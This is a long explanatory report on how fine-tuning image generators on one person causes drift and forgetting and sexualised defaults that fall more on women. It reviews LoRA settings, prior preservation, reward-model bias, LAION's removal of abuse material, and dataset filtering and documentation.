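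The conflict may come from a scaling constant that often goes unnoticed. LoRA software commonly multiplies the update AB by this constant divided by the rank. If the constant is 1, the multiplier is 1/64 at rank 64 and 1 at rank 1, so the smaller LoRA can learn much faster. When Yeh and colleagues set the constant to 1, the usual effect of a larger LoRA reversed in some runs. The desk experiment also compared the two models after the same number of steps, when the rank 1 model had already trained far longer than it needed to learn the desk.

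Lowering the rank is therefore not a safe substitute for watching checkpoints. *Understanding LoRA Rank Trade-offs in Diffusion Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that people often choose a rank informally, sometimes borrowing one from work on language models, and that few controlled comparisons exist.

Two newer training methods lose less likeness. The T-LoRA method of Soboleva and colleagues uses fewer of the LoRA's ranks at noisy steps and more at clean ones. At a full rank of 64, it raised prompt match from 0.232 to 0.256, while likeness fell only from 0.901 to 0.900. Wu and colleagues added small random changes to the weights during training, which makes it harder for the model to learn exact copies. For DreamBooth models of people, this raised prompt match from 0.186 to 0.205 and likeness from 0.642 to 0.696. However, it also slows learning, and likeness fell slightly when training was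 short.

### Lower adapter strength

The last remedy needs no retraining. The user can scale a LoRA's update when generating pictures:

W' = W + α · ΔW

ΔW is the update AB, and α is the adapter strength. (Training software often uses "alpha" for a different setting, the constant it divides by the rank.) At α = 1 the model runs as trained, and at α = 0 it is the base model. At α = 0.7 every change to the weights is 30% smaller, but likeness need not fall by 30%, because the network's output does not depend linearly on its weights.

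Lowering the strength α can restore some response to the prompt, but it weakens everything in ΔW at once, so the face fades along with the jacket and the living room. The user has to find an acceptable value by trial, lowering α from 1 while keeping the starting noise fixed. If the likeness disappears before the jacket does, the remaining option is to train again with better photographs or captions. That requires having the photographs, so someone who has downloaded a finished LoRA can change only its strength.

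## How training on one person changes unrelated prompts

Lowering the adapter strength until the living room disappears helps with prompts that contain the trigger word. But fine-tuning also changes what the model draws for prompts without it, such as "a woman", "a street" or "a vase of flowers", and a user who looks only at portraits may never notice. To measure the change, researchers give the base model and the tuned model the same prompt and starting noise, so any difference between the two pictures comes from the tuning.

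### How the change spreads

Training can lower the loss by changing what the model generates for either the trigger word or the class word. Usually it changes both, so images generated for "woman" start to look more like the woman in the training photographs.

Other words move too, because they pass through the same weights. Take a single layer that multiplies a word's vector x by a matrix W. One training step on that word replaces W with

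W − η · g · xᵀ

Here η is the learning rate, and g is the gradient, which gives the direction in which the layer's output raises the error. For any other word, with vector u, the same step changes the layer's output by

−η · (xᵀu) · g

The number xᵀu measures how much the two vectors have in common. Suppose it is 1 for the trained word with itself, 0.6 for a closely related word and 0.05 for "bicycle". The related word then gets 60% of the change and "bicycle" gets 5%. Only a word with xᵀu = 0 is unaffected. These proportions are a rough guide, because a real network has many layers and a LoRA limits which changes are possible. But they explain why the class word should change most, nearby words less and distant words least, and why 1,500 small steps can add up to a visible change even in images of a bicycle.

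Ruiz and colleagues measured how far the class word drifts toward the training subject. They tuned Google's Imagen on 15 objects and pets, prompted it for other members of the same class, and scored how closely the results resembled real photographs of the subject. These images scored 0.664, while images meant to show the subject scored 0.712, so a prompt for any dog was producing something close to the dog used in training.

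In *SingleInsert*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2023) describe the same fault in models tuned on a single photograph of a face. They argue that the model's meaning for the word "face" shifts towards the photograph, and that this makes the model follow other instructions less well.

### What the trigger word brings with it

A trigger word can also bring its existing meaning into the output. According to *An Improved Method for Personalizing Diffusion Models* (Zeng, Suganuma and Okatani, 2024), the earliest DreamBooth code for Stable Diffusion used the rare word "sks", and the widely used Hugging Face version kept it. SKS is also the name of a rifle. *DomainGallery* (Duan, Hong and colleagues, 2024) found that Stable Diffusion had learned this meaning and that prompts containing "sks" produced military elements such as a helmet.

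Fine-tuning hides the trigger word's old meaning without removing it. Duan and colleagues tuned models on ten pictures of one kind of thing, such as watercolours of dogs, then kept the trigger word and changed the class word. Military elements from the trigger word's old meaning reappeared with every earlier method they tried. Traits also leaked between the trigger word and the class word. After training on paintings of houses, one method sometimes drew a house when the prompt named something else. In other pictures, the painting style faded because the model had partly attached it to "house".

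They expect less trouble when the subject is one person or pet, because users nearly always type the trigger word and class word together, and training gradually overrides the pair's old meaning. The risk returns if someone types the trigger word alone or with a different class word. Duan and colleagues address this by first training the model briefly to give the same noise estimate with or without the trigger word. A simpler precaution is to try the word in the untuned model and choose another if the pictures share a theme.

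Even a trigger word with no earlier meaning can weaken the effect of the rest of the prompt. In *Mitigating Semantic Collapsing Problem in Generative Personalization with Test-Time Embedding Adjustment*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) tuned models on 16 photographs of one man. They compared 200 varied sentences containing the word "man" with copies that used the trigger word instead. As training went on, the text encoder's outputs for the trigger-word sentences moved away from those for the "man" versions. They also became more like one another and more like the output for a bare request for a portrait.

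The pictures changed in the same way, with likeness rising as the match with the rest of the prompt, such as "holding a cat", fell. Bui and colleagues trace this to the trigger word's vector, which the loss does not constrain and which grew much longer than the vectors of ordinary words. They improved the match without retraining by moving the vector partway back towards the class word's during generation.

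This differs from language drift, because the model may still be able to generate a cat. A user can tell the two apart by replacing the trigger word with "man". If the cat comes back, the trigger word was keeping it out of the image.

### Open-world forgetting

Laria, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2024) ran the widest test of how far the change reaches, in *Assessing Open-World Forgetting in Generative Image Model Customization*. They use "open-world forgetting" to mean damage to anything the base model could do, a range too broad for any fixed list of classes to cover. They tuned models on ten subjects, using about five photographs of each: a lamp, a vase, two people, a cat, a dog, a lighthouse, a waterfall, a bicycle and a car.

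The main experiments used DreamBooth with a LoRA on Stable Diffusion 1.5 for 1,500 steps. They also used prior preservation, the usual remedy for drift, with 200 general images of the class, so the results show the drift that remains despite it.

They first took 10,000 prompts that users had written for Stable Diffusion and ran each one through the base model and the tuned models. Most of the prompts had nothing to do with the ten subjects, yet almost all the pictures changed to some extent. Many differed only in colour or small details. In the most extreme cases, the content, colours and composition all changed, and the picture no longer matched its prompt.

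Laria and colleagues then tested whether the models still recognised ordinary things. A diffusion model can classify a photograph by estimating the noise added to it, once for each class name. The name that gives the smallest error is the model's answer. If tuning has altered the model's concept of "frog", that name will give a larger error on photographs of frogs.

| Test set | Photographs per class | Base model accuracy (%) | After DreamBooth (%) | Largest fall in one class (points) |
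|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 50 | 81.60 | 75.92 | 32.40 |
| STL10 | 50 | 93.00 | 91.30 | 18.60 |
| Pets | 14 | 86.87 | 82.61 | 36.43 |
| Flowers | 5 | 50.00 | 46.61 | 64.00 |
| Food | 5 | 71.09 | 65.48 | 56.00 |
| ObjectNet | 5 | 28.50 | 25.26 | 56.00 |
| Aircraft | 5 | 23.40 | 19.36 | 58.00 |

The accuracies are averages over the ten tuned models. Accuracy on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, fell by 5.68 points. Its classes include cats, dogs and cars, which were also among the ten training subjects, so part of that loss may be drift in closely related words. The flower and aircraft results are better evidence of drift in unrelated words, because none of the models had trained on either. Accuracy on each fell by three to four points or slightly more.

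The falls of about 60 points in single classes are the most quoted results but the least reliable. In one example, models misclassified a vacuum cleaner as a microwave, a drill or a laptop. These test sets have only five photographs per class, so a 60-point fall means that models misclassified three more photographs than before. These falls are also the worst among roughly a hundred classes, and picking the worst of so many small samples exaggerates the damage. The 32-point fall on CIFAR10 is much stronger evidence because it comes from 50 photographs per class.

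Tuning all the weights did more harm than tuning a LoRA, and CIFAR10 accuracy fell to 69.86%. A LoRA therefore offers some protection, but much less than one might expect from its small size.

Images can also change in appearance while still showing what the prompt describes. For 19 simple prompts, Laria and colleagues generated 1,000 images from each model and measured the distance between the base model's images and each tuned model's. As a control, they compared two sets of images from the base model, generated with different starting noise. On one standard measure, the average distance was 1.41 after DreamBooth, compared with 0.01 for the control. The distance was largest for the pedestrian prompt, at 3.22, ahead of the prompts for a forest and a street. Even for an empty prompt, it was 0.59, compared with 0.02 for the control.

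The pedestrian figure matters for personal models, but it is an average over ten subjects, only two of which are people. It therefore doesn't show how strongly training on a person changes strangers in a street scene.

When Laria and colleagues changed the background colour in the training images, the colours of unrelated pictures shifted too. This is another reason to vary the backgrounds.

Words close to the subject drifted more than distant ones, consistent with the calculation for a single layer. The test used ten near-synonyms for each subject, such as "hound" and "puppy" for the dog. Pictures of dogs in general lost much of their variety in breed and viewpoint. All ten words for "person" referred to men ("gent", "bloke", "chap" and so on), so the experiment doesn't show how far "woman" drifts after a model is tuned on one woman.

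Laria and colleagues also applied DreamBooth to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX.1 [dev] and Sana, which are all transformers. The pictures shifted by similar amounts, so these newer designs do not prevent the drift. The researchers did not repeat the recognition tests on those models.

A later paper by much the same team, however, found almost no average loss. *DriftScope* (Laria, Han and colleagues, 2026) judged each class by the pictures the tuned model generated of it. On CIFAR10, the average change in accuracy ranged from −2.22 to +0.96 points across three versions of Stable Diffusion. But results varied widely with the tuned subject. On flowers, Stable Diffusion 1.5 lost 2.88 points on average, with a standard deviation of 12.21 across subjects. Finding no damage in one personal model is therefore weak evidence that the next will be undamaged.

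Their new tool searches for the words whose attention patterns differ most between a base model and its tuned version. After training on a dog, the list for Stable Diffusion 2.1 included "dog", as expected, but also "woman" and "car". For Stable Diffusion 3.5 it included "bible" and "dragon". These lists hint that training affects unrelated words, but for DreamBooth the tool did not separate changed words from stable ones very well. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, pictures for the words ranked as most changed and least changed had the same average similarity to the base model's pictures, 0.81.

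### Prior preservation and drift correction

For prior preservation, Ruiz and colleagues had the base model generate the class pictures itself before training, from the class word alone (for example "a dog"). Leaving out the weights for individual noise steps, the loss becomes

E[ ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, c, t)‖² + λ · ‖ε′ − ε_θ(x′_s, c′, s)‖² ]

The term before the plus sign is the usual loss on the subject's photographs. In the term after it, x′_s is a class picture at noise step s, c′ is its caption and ε′ is the noise in it. The number λ sets how much the class pictures count.

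Drift correction, which Laria and colleagues proposed in their 2024 paper, changes one term:

E[ ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, c, t)‖² + λ · ‖ε_base(x′_s, c′, s) − ε_θ(x′_s, c′, s)‖² ]

ε_base, the base model's estimate of the noise, replaces the true noise ε′. The tuned model therefore has to match the base model's predictions for the class pictures, including its mistakes, rather than the true noise.

Even the base model never estimates the noise perfectly. Under prior preservation, an unchanged model therefore still has an error on the class pictures, and training keeps adjusting the weights to fit those particular 200 images. With drift correction, that error is exactly zero for an unchanged model, so the class pictures affect training only once the model starts to drift, and they then move it back towards the base model.

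On CIFAR10, accuracy fell from 81.60% for the base model to 63.24% after tuning with no class pictures. Prior preservation brought it to 75.92%, recovering about two-thirds of the loss, and adding drift correction brought it to 80.98%. Drift correction alone reached 80.60%, so it accounts for nearly all of the combined recovery.

The remedy reduced the largest fall in a single CIFAR10 class from 32.4 points to 14, and the average distance between the base and tuned models' pictures from 1.41 to 0.27. Likeness to the subject hardly changed (0.424 before, 0.428 after), and prompt match fell slightly, from 0.790 to 0.780. The remedy corrected colour drift less completely, reducing it from 0.56 to 0.30, compared with 0.11 between two sets of pictures from the same base model.

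Laria and colleagues also ran a user study with 24 people. Each trial showed a picture from the base model between two others, one from a model tuned with drift correction and one from a model tuned without it. Participants chose the picture more similar to the middle one, and they picked the corrected model's 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Because participants judged similarity, the study supports the claim that drift correction reduces visible change. It doesn't show that people liked the corrected pictures better, though the paper describes the result as a preference.

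Wu and colleagues had included a very similar loss in SingleInsert a year earlier. The loss compares the tuned and untuned models' responses to the class word, using the subject's own photograph with noise added, so it needs no class pictures. Drift correction requires running the base model during training, but with a LoRA this takes no second copy of the model, as Duan and colleagues point out for a similar loss of their own. The software can briefly switch the LoRA off and use the weights underneath.

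### What prior preservation costs

The most obvious drawback is time. Ruiz and colleagues generated about 1,000 class pictures per subject, which Zeng and colleagues note can take longer than the training itself. Many of those pictures are probably unnecessary. In Laria and colleagues' tests, 50 class pictures gave a CIFAR10 accuracy of 76.10%, 200 gave 75.92%, and 2,000 gave 77.12%. Those differences are smaller than the variation between subjects. Colour drift did improve, however, falling from 0.64 with 50 pictures to 0.51 with 2,000.

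Prior preservation slightly reduces likeness. In the Imagen experiment, it cut the resemblance between the subject and images generated from the class word from 0.664 to 0.493, but it also lowered the subject's likeness from 0.712 to 0.684. Someone who judges a personal model only by likeness may leave prior preservation off and miss the damage to other images, because portraits of the subject would not show it.

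Zeng and colleagues found that ordinary members of the class could come out blurred and less realistic. After 200 steps with prior preservation, "a photo of cat" looked clearly worse than with their own method, which uses no class pictures. *APT* (2025), a paper on training with limited data, warns that the model can also overfit to the auxiliary images. A few hundred class pictures are still a small training set, so they carry some of the same risks as the subject's photographs.

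The class pictures can also be biased. If the class word is "office worker" and the base model draws three-quarters of its office workers with glasses, prior preservation trains the tuned model to keep doing so. If a user instead supplies outside photographs in which everyone wears glasses, training strengthens that association. The same applies to clothing and apparent age. Prior preservation can keep a class word from moving towards one person, but it doesn't distinguish correct associations from skewed ones.

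This is an inference from the loss, and direct measurements are lacking. The closest test is in *Generating Synthetic Data via Augmentations for Improved Facial Resemblance* (2025), which describes DreamBooth face models trained with class pictures from outside photo collections instead of ones generated by the model itself. The photos differed from the model's own pictures in viewpoint and cropping. The model's output for the class word degraded, and one visible sign was a purple tint. The experiment shows that badly matched class pictures can damage the model's output, but it did not vary age or clothing.

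Since 50 class pictures provide most of the benefit, a user can look through all of them before training and easily remove a few unsuitable ones. Replacing the whole set with very different pictures is riskier, given the result with outside photographs. Drift correction depends less on the class pictures, because the tuned model does not have to reproduce them. However, it faithfully copies the base model's behaviour, so any bias the base model associates with the class word remains.

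Other remedies don't use class pictures. *Preserve and Personalize* (2025) adds a penalty that grows as the tuned weights move away from the original ones. A single number sets the strength of the penalty, and a stronger penalty makes it harder for the model to learn the subject. This method protects all prompts, whereas class pictures mainly protect prompts about the class.

Zeng and colleagues train for less time. They first train the vector of a new word for about 100 steps, so that it roughly describes the subject, and then fine-tune the network, usually for 200 to 400 steps. They report that forgetting does not occur with so few updates, but they only compared images of ordinary members of the class by eye, which would not reveal a change in pedestrians or aircraft. Laria and colleagues' much worse result without class pictures came after 1,500 steps, so the two findings are compatible.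 A short run may well be safe, but Zeng and colleagues' experiment can't establish the degree of risk.

### Several subjects in one model

A family or a small company may want several people in the same model. If the model is trained on them one after another, each new subject can alter the earlier ones. Lan, Maeda and colleagues call this "concept bleed-through" in *Adversarial Perturbation Shield*, a paper for the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. In their examples, a model trained on a table and then a chair mixes the two, and when a model is trained on a vase and then a flower, one intrudes on the other, even though the prompt names only one.

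The weights explain why. After two subjects, each with its own LoRA update, the tuned matrix is

W′ = W + A_1B_1 + A_2B_2

Every word in a prompt passes through both updates, so a prompt for the vase also picks up any change the flower's update makes to its words. Loading two separately trained LoRAs at full strength adds their updates in the same way and can cause the same interference.

Lan and colleagues measured forgetting in 100 sequences of two subjects. They compared generated pictures of the first subject with real photographs of it, before and after the model learned the second. The distance between generated and real pictures grew by 8.25 for DreamBooth and by 3.96 for Custom Diffusion, which tunes only the key and value matrices of cross-attention. It grew by only 0.22 to 0.27 for methods designed to learn subjects in sequence, and by zero for textual inversion, because that method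 never changes the base model's weights.

One proposed remedy alters the training photographs by adding a pattern too faint for people to notice. The pattern changes no pixel value by more than about 3%, but it moves the photograph's compressed form towards that of an unrelated image. For example, the compressed form of a chair photograph might move towards that of a photograph of a loaf of bread. The new subject then has less in common with the earlier subjects inside the model.

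The pattern made the model's pictures look more like their subjects, but it helped less with forgetting, because the sequential methods had already prevented most of it. With C-LoRA, one of these methods, the average distance from the real photographs fell from 2.95 to 1.99, but forgetting rose slightly, from 0.23 to 0.32. With CIDM, the best of these methods, forgetting stayed at 0.22.

Two people's faces have more in common than a table and a chair, so bleed between people could well be stronger, but the experiments covered only objects and animals. The simplest protection is to train every person from a fresh base model and load one LoRA at a time. Lensa started each order from a new copy of the model, so one customer's face could not affect another's avatars.

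### Using a reference photograph instead

A further group of methods avoids training on the person altogether. The user supplies a photograph with each prompt, and an image encoder turns it into vectors that the generator can read. IP-Adapter, released in 2023, adds a second set of cross-attention layers for these vectors:

Attention(Q, K, V) + s · Attention(Q, K_p, V_p)

K and V come from the prompt, as before, and K_p and V_p come from the photograph. Developers train the added layers once, on a large collection of images, and leave the base weights frozen. The number s sets how strongly the photograph influences the picture. At s = 0, the model produces exactly the same picture as the base model.

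Language drift towards the user therefore cannot occur. Generating portraits does not change how the model interprets "woman", and nothing of one user's face remains in the weights to affect the next user's prompt. The model also has no small training set to memorise.

The reference photograph can still disturb the rest of the generated image, because the added attention acts on every position, including the background. PuLID (2024) addresses this while training the adapter by running the same prompt with and without the face and penalising differences in how the model responds to the rest of the prompt. Drift correction similarly compares a tuned model with its base. InfiniteYou (2025) applies the approach to FLUX, feeding in the face through a side network. Newer general models, such as FLUX.2 [klein] (2026), accept reference images as ordinary input and need no separate adapter.

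Early methods that work from a reference photograph without tuning on each person did not follow prompts especially well. Wu and colleagues, who developed a competing method called SingleInsert, tested several systems on 100 photographs of faces and counted how often each made the changes described in the prompt. Two methods without per-person tuning, ELITE and FastComposer, succeeded 57.5% and 40.5% of the time, compared with 51.5% for DreamBooth and 69.5% for textual inversion. They also carried over more of the photograph's background, with a similarity of 0.658 each, compared with 0.578 for DreamBooth. Both date from 2023, and later adapters aimed to fix these faults.

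One published figure seems to contradict the claim that reference methods do not forget. Lan and colleagues report a forgetting score of 6.91 for InstantBooth, almost as bad as DreamBooth's, even though InstantBooth is supposed to work without tuning on each subject. A frozen model cannot forget, so they presumably retrained part of the system for each new subject. The protection depends on a product leaving its weights unchanged, which is worth checking because an app can combine a reference photograph with a LoRA.

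Reference methods keep all of the base model's associations, and the adapter adds others from its own training images, which may include a tendency to copy the apparent age in the photograph. As with selfies, the base model fills in whatever a headshot leaves out, including the clothes and figure.

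## Why the drift is often sexualised, and more so for women

When the prompt and the training photographs don't specify a person's clothes or pose, the base model fills them in from what it has learned about people in general. An overtrained or drifting personal model follows its prompts less closely, so more of the picture comes from these defaults. If the defaults are more sexualised for women than for men, the unwanted pictures of women will also be more sexualised, even when every photograph and prompt was ordinary.

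This explanation is an inference from separate experiments. Some measured how much less closely models follow prompts after being tuned on people, and others measured sexualised bias in untuned models. None counted sexualised pictures before and after tuning on one person.

### What a weakened prompt leaves open

Simple arithmetic shows how the two effects could combine. Let q be the share of pictures in which the model ignores the clothing named in the prompt, and b the share that come out sexualised when nothing determines the clothing. The rate of unwanted pictures is then roughly q × b. With invented values of b, 10% for women and 4% for men, the rates would be:

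| Subject | Model ignores the prompt in 5% of pictures | Model ignores the prompt in 30% of pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.5% | 3.0% |
| Men | 0.2% | 1.2% |

Tuning has widened the gap between women and men from 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points without teaching the model anything about gender. In practice, tuning can also raise or lower b.

The best evidence that a model's defaults supply what the prompt leaves out comes from *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (Wu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2023). The researchers wrote about 73,000 sets of three prompts that differed only in whether the person was a woman, a man or of unstated gender. They ran each set through three untuned versions of Stable Diffusion, using the same starting noise for all three prompts. Objects named in the prompt appeared at similar rates for women and men, but other objects appeared at different rates.

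Pictures from gender-neutral prompts were also closer to pictures from prompts for men than to those from prompts for women. "Person" is therefore not a neutral class word, at least in these models. The experiment dealt with objects and layout, so it supports the general mechanism but gives no value for b.

### Sexual associations in the encoders

Some of the bias is already in the network that processes the prompt. Early versions of Stable Diffusion took their text encoder from CLIP, a pair of networks that learn to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. Wolfe, Yang and colleagues tested nine CLIP models for a bias known from psychology (*Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification*, 2022). People with this bias attribute fewer emotions and other human qualities to someone they see as a sexual object.

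One experiment used standard photographs of ten women, each showing the same emotions both fully and partly clothed. Most of the AI models tested associated anger and sadness more strongly with the fully clothed photographs. A captioning program built on CLIP used words for emotion less than half as often when the woman was partly clothed.

Another experiment used photographs of women and men at work, excluding any that were sexually suggestive. The models associated the women's photographs more strongly with descriptions of sex, relative to descriptions of the job, than the men's. The difference was statistically significant in eight of the nine models for business, seven for medicine and three for science. The largest effect was 1.20 standard deviations, where 0.8 counts as large.

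These figures measure associations between vectors, which a generator may weaken or strengthen when it makes a picture. The women in the standard photographs were all white, so that experiment cannot explain why Heikkilä and her colleague of Chinese heritage got more sexualised avatars than their white colleague. Many newer generators also use other text encoders, so the figures are not a guide to 2026 models.

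### Optimising pictures for a quality score

Developers often judge pictures with a reward model, a network trained to predict which picture people would prefer. They use its scores to choose training images, fine-tune generators and pick the best of several outputs. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested what else changes when the score goes up.

They left the generator's weights alone and adjusted only the starting noise ε, looking for

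ε* = arg max R(G(ε, p), p)

Here p is the prompt, G(ε, p) is the picture the generator makes from it, and R is the reward model's score. The full procedure also discourages unnatural noise. The researchers took up to 100 small steps towards a higher score, then compared the final picture with the first. Their prompts described women and men of six ethnic groups, many in everyday situations such as riding a bike or holding a book.

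Optimising for a reward model called PickScore had the strongest effect. On average across three generators, it raised the share of pictures a classifier flagged as sexual by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. If the classifier had flagged 5 in 100 pictures of women before optimisation, it would flag about 24 afterwards.

Such classifiers can be biased too, flagging a woman's body more readily than a man's. Abdel Magid and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the visible person was bare skin, excluding the face. That share rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men, so classifier bias alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

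The study used fast models that generate a picture in one step and involved no fine-tuning, so it gives no rate for personal models. It does show which way PickScore pushes a picture, and a developer who fine-tuned a base model to raise that score would risk building the same push into the weights. An avatar app that generated many portraits and kept the highest-scoring ones could also end up with more sexualised pictures, even if nothing was wrong with the personal model.

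Reward models may also help explain other unrequested changes. When the researchers started from pictures of people who were not white and optimised for two other reward models, ImageReward and HPS, using prompts that did not mention ethnicity, 76.1% and 89.2% of the pictures respectively were classified as showing a white person. Some users of avatar and headshot apps complained of lighter skin, though nobody has shown that those apps used reward-model scores.

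### Neutral and unflattering descriptions

In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, a study of beauty standards, Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used two untuned models to generate 5,984 pictures of women, men and non-binary people. The prompts described each person's appearance in flattering, neutral or unflattering terms. Sixty women and non-binary people in the UK then rated 1,200 of the pictures, and each picture received three ratings.

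Participants rated nudity or sexualisation on a six-point scale, and 22% of the ratings fell in the upper half. According to the paper, neutral prompts for women received significantly lower ratings than unflattering prompts for women and than flattering or unflattering prompts for men. In these ratings, then, women did not always come out more sexualised.

However, the direction of those comparisons is uncertain. Dinkar and colleagues calculated them with statsmodels, a statistics package that subtracts the mean of the first group listed from the mean of the second. Read that way, their table shows higher ratings for the neutral prompts for women, the opposite of what the text reports. Resolving this would require checking the raw ratings.

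Even if the text is right, the result is compatible with the PickScore experiment. Dinkar and colleagues compared ratings of finished pictures, whereas Abdel Magid and colleagues measured the change that optimisation caused. The rate for a neutral prompt can start low and still rise a lot once a reward model steers the picture.

The overall figures do not depend on the disputed comparisons. Participants judged the people in 74% of the pictures to be between 18 and 34, and the raters agreed fairly well. In the same paper, unflattering prompts for non-binary people produced younger-looking pictures than prompts for women did, but the direction of this result is also uncertain. If models generally default to young-looking people, this would matter for personal models in the same way as sexualised defaults, because a model that ignores a stated age falls back on its default age.

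### Where the habits come from

Web pictures and their captions are the most obvious source of the bias. A model trained on them learns which words appear with which pictures, including the sexual language people attach to pictures of women. Wolfe and colleagues attribute the bias they found to this material. One of their nine models was trained on a different web collection from the other eight, which let them check whether the bias extended beyond a single collection. But all nine were trained on unfiltered or lightly filtered web pictures, so the study had no model trained on carefully chosen pictures for comparison.

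Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024), in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, came closer to testing the cause. They started with random noise and adjusted it until a CLIP model judged it a good match for a piece of text. A safety checker flagged the resulting pictures far more often for famous women's names than for famous men's. The number of flagged pictures fell notably when the researchers used the same type of network trained on a different web collection, and rose again with a third. Since the network's design stayed the same, much of the difference probably came from the training data. The method searches for whatever fits the text best, so its rates are weak evidence of how often a generator would draw such a picture.

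Preference data is another source, and developers collect it in different ways. PickScore was trained on choices from a web app where anonymous users typed in prompts and picked the picture they liked better. For ImageReward, annotators rated each picture for harmlessness, realism and fit to the prompt before ranking the pictures. PickScore had the stronger effect, but its anonymous users may not be the reason, because the two reward models also differ in other ways. ImageReward also raised the flagged rate more for women with one of the three generators.

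Preference data needs the same safety checks as any other training data. Abdel Magid and colleagues cite an earlier audit that found child sexual abuse material in one public collection.

A personal model can also inherit sexualised defaults from a community checkpoint, a version of a base model that a user has trained further and shared. Some of these have had extra training on adult sexual images. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Generative ML and CSAM*, a joint report with the child-safety nonprofit Thorn, describes how advances in the open-source community led to increasingly realistic adult content. (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.)

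If someone tunes a personal model on such a checkpoint, the weights become

W′ = W + ΔW_checkpoint + α · ΔW_person

The user's adapter strength α multiplies only the last term, so lowering it to zero removes the person but leaves the checkpoint's changes in place. Prior preservation does not help either, because the checkpoint generates the class pictures. Starting again from the original developer's release fixes the problem.

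### Filtering the training data

A developer can address the defaults by removing sexual images before training the base model. The best-documented case is LAION-5B, an index of about 5.8 billion web pictures and captions used to train Stable Diffusion and other models.

Thiel reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (December 2023) that the index contained links to child sexual abuse material. 404 Media reports 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside organisations validated 1,008. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the search relied mainly on hashes, digital fingerprints that software compares with those of known abuse images. The researchers did not view the material, and they reported the links to child-protection organisations.

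The nonprofit that made the index, also called LAION, withdrew it at once. LAION (2024) then announced a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. It had removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 validated ones, after comparing the index with fingerprint lists from three partner organisations. LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead. The bound covers only material already on the lists, since fingerprint matching cannot find a picture that nobody has recorded.

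Abuse material has to be removed whatever its effect on a model's output, but about a thousand links to it among 5.8 billion are unlikely to explain why ordinary prompts for adult women produce sexualised pictures. LAION's second change matters more for that problem. It released Re-LAION-5B in two versions, and the stricter one leaves out about 176 million entries, or 3% of the original, including most of the sexual images. Training one generator on each version and counting the unwanted pictures would test the effect directly, but the announcement reports no such test.

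A model trained on filtered data can still produce sexualised images. Dinkar and colleagues studied two generators, one of which Freepik had developed and trained only on pictures labelled safe for work. Participants still rated some of that generator's pictures as sexualised, and the ratings for the two generators did not differ significantly. Freepik's labels may have missed some images, and a filter that removes nudity can still let through pictures with revealing clothes and suggestive poses.

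Filters also miss some of the images they are meant to remove, and they remove other images as well. Koltermann (2026), in *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, describes how a team led by Ana-Maria Cretu at the German research centre CISPA tested more than twenty automatic methods for finding pictures of children in training data. The methods found about 94% of them. In a dataset with 100 million such pictures, a 6% miss rate would leave 6 million. When the team trained generators on filtered and unfiltered data, filtering gave only limited protection.

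Filtering also made women generated for the word "mother" look noticeably older, probably because many of the removed pictures had shown younger mothers with their babies. A safety measure in the base model can therefore change how old people look before anyone tunes the model on pictures of a person.

Cleaning a dataset does not change models already trained on the old version. A personal model made today from a base model released before August 2024 still builds on weights trained on the earlier data.

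### Keeping images of children apart from adult sexual content

According to Fortune (2023), researchers believed before Thiel's report that generators could produce abuse imagery only by combining what they had learned from adult pornography and from harmless photographs of children. The report showed that some models had also trained on abuse material. Removing every illegal image from the training data would still leave models able to combine what they learned from the other two kinds.

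Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), written with the nonprofit All Tech Is Human, addresses this by recommending that developers of open models make their best efforts to keep pictures of children out of any training set that contains adult sexual content. According to the guidance, this separation should have a significant benefit, partly because it makes deliberate misuse harder and partly because it makes an innocent prompt less likely to produce abusive content by accident. The accidental risk is the relevant one for a personal model whose prompts have lost some of their effect.

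Developers can keep children and adult sexual images from being combined by removing either one from the training data. Cretu's results are a reason not to rely on removing children, because automatic filters miss too many pictures and the removal also worsens results for related words. A general-purpose model also has to draw families and schools. Removing adult sexual images is more practical for most products, since a model for portraits, headshots and avatars doesn't need them, although the filters will also miss some of these images.

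Nine companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Stability AI, committed to the wider set of principles in April 2024 (Thorn, 2024). Progress on separation has been slower than on removing known abuse material. Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) reports that several leading companies had filtered training datasets, but that more of them needed a way to deal with harmful combinations. The report relies partly on the companies' own accounts. It also warns that ordinary adult-content filters can miss signs specific to abuse material, so developers need specialised tools to detect it.

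Later training can undo a developer's efforts to keep photographs of children separate from adult sexual images. If a base model has learned from photographs of children and someone then trains it further on adult sexual images, the resulting checkpoint has learned from both. This is a stronger reason for an app to avoid such checkpoints altogether than the risk of embarrassing portraits.

### Judging a base model by its documentation

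Someone choosing a base model can rarely inspect its training data, but can read its model card, the document that describes how the developer made and tested it. The most useful details are where the pictures came from, whether the developer removed adult sexual images, and whether it checked for abuse material against fingerprint lists as well as with a classifier. A claim like "filtered for safety" includes none of these details. LAION concluded from its own experience that current filters alone are not reliable enough.

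In its 2024 guidance, Thorn asks developers to include a child safety section describing the steps they took against misuse. The section should state whether the training data kept depictions of children separate from adult sexual content. In a checklist, Thorn also calls for open documentation of the training set, especially for open-source models, which users can keep training after release.

Model cards should also name any reward model the developer used for fine-tuning or for selecting pictures. A high preference score is a poor reason to choose a base model for portraits of women unless the developer also publishes separate rates of unrequested sexual content for women and men. A combined rate can hide the problem. If a model sexualises 6% of women and no men, the combined rate in a test with equal numbers of each is 3%.

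A community checkpoint's history matters as much as the original model card. Its page should identify the release it came from, every later round of training, and any other checkpoints merged into it. If part of that history is missing, the original developer's assurances no longer cover the weights the user would download.

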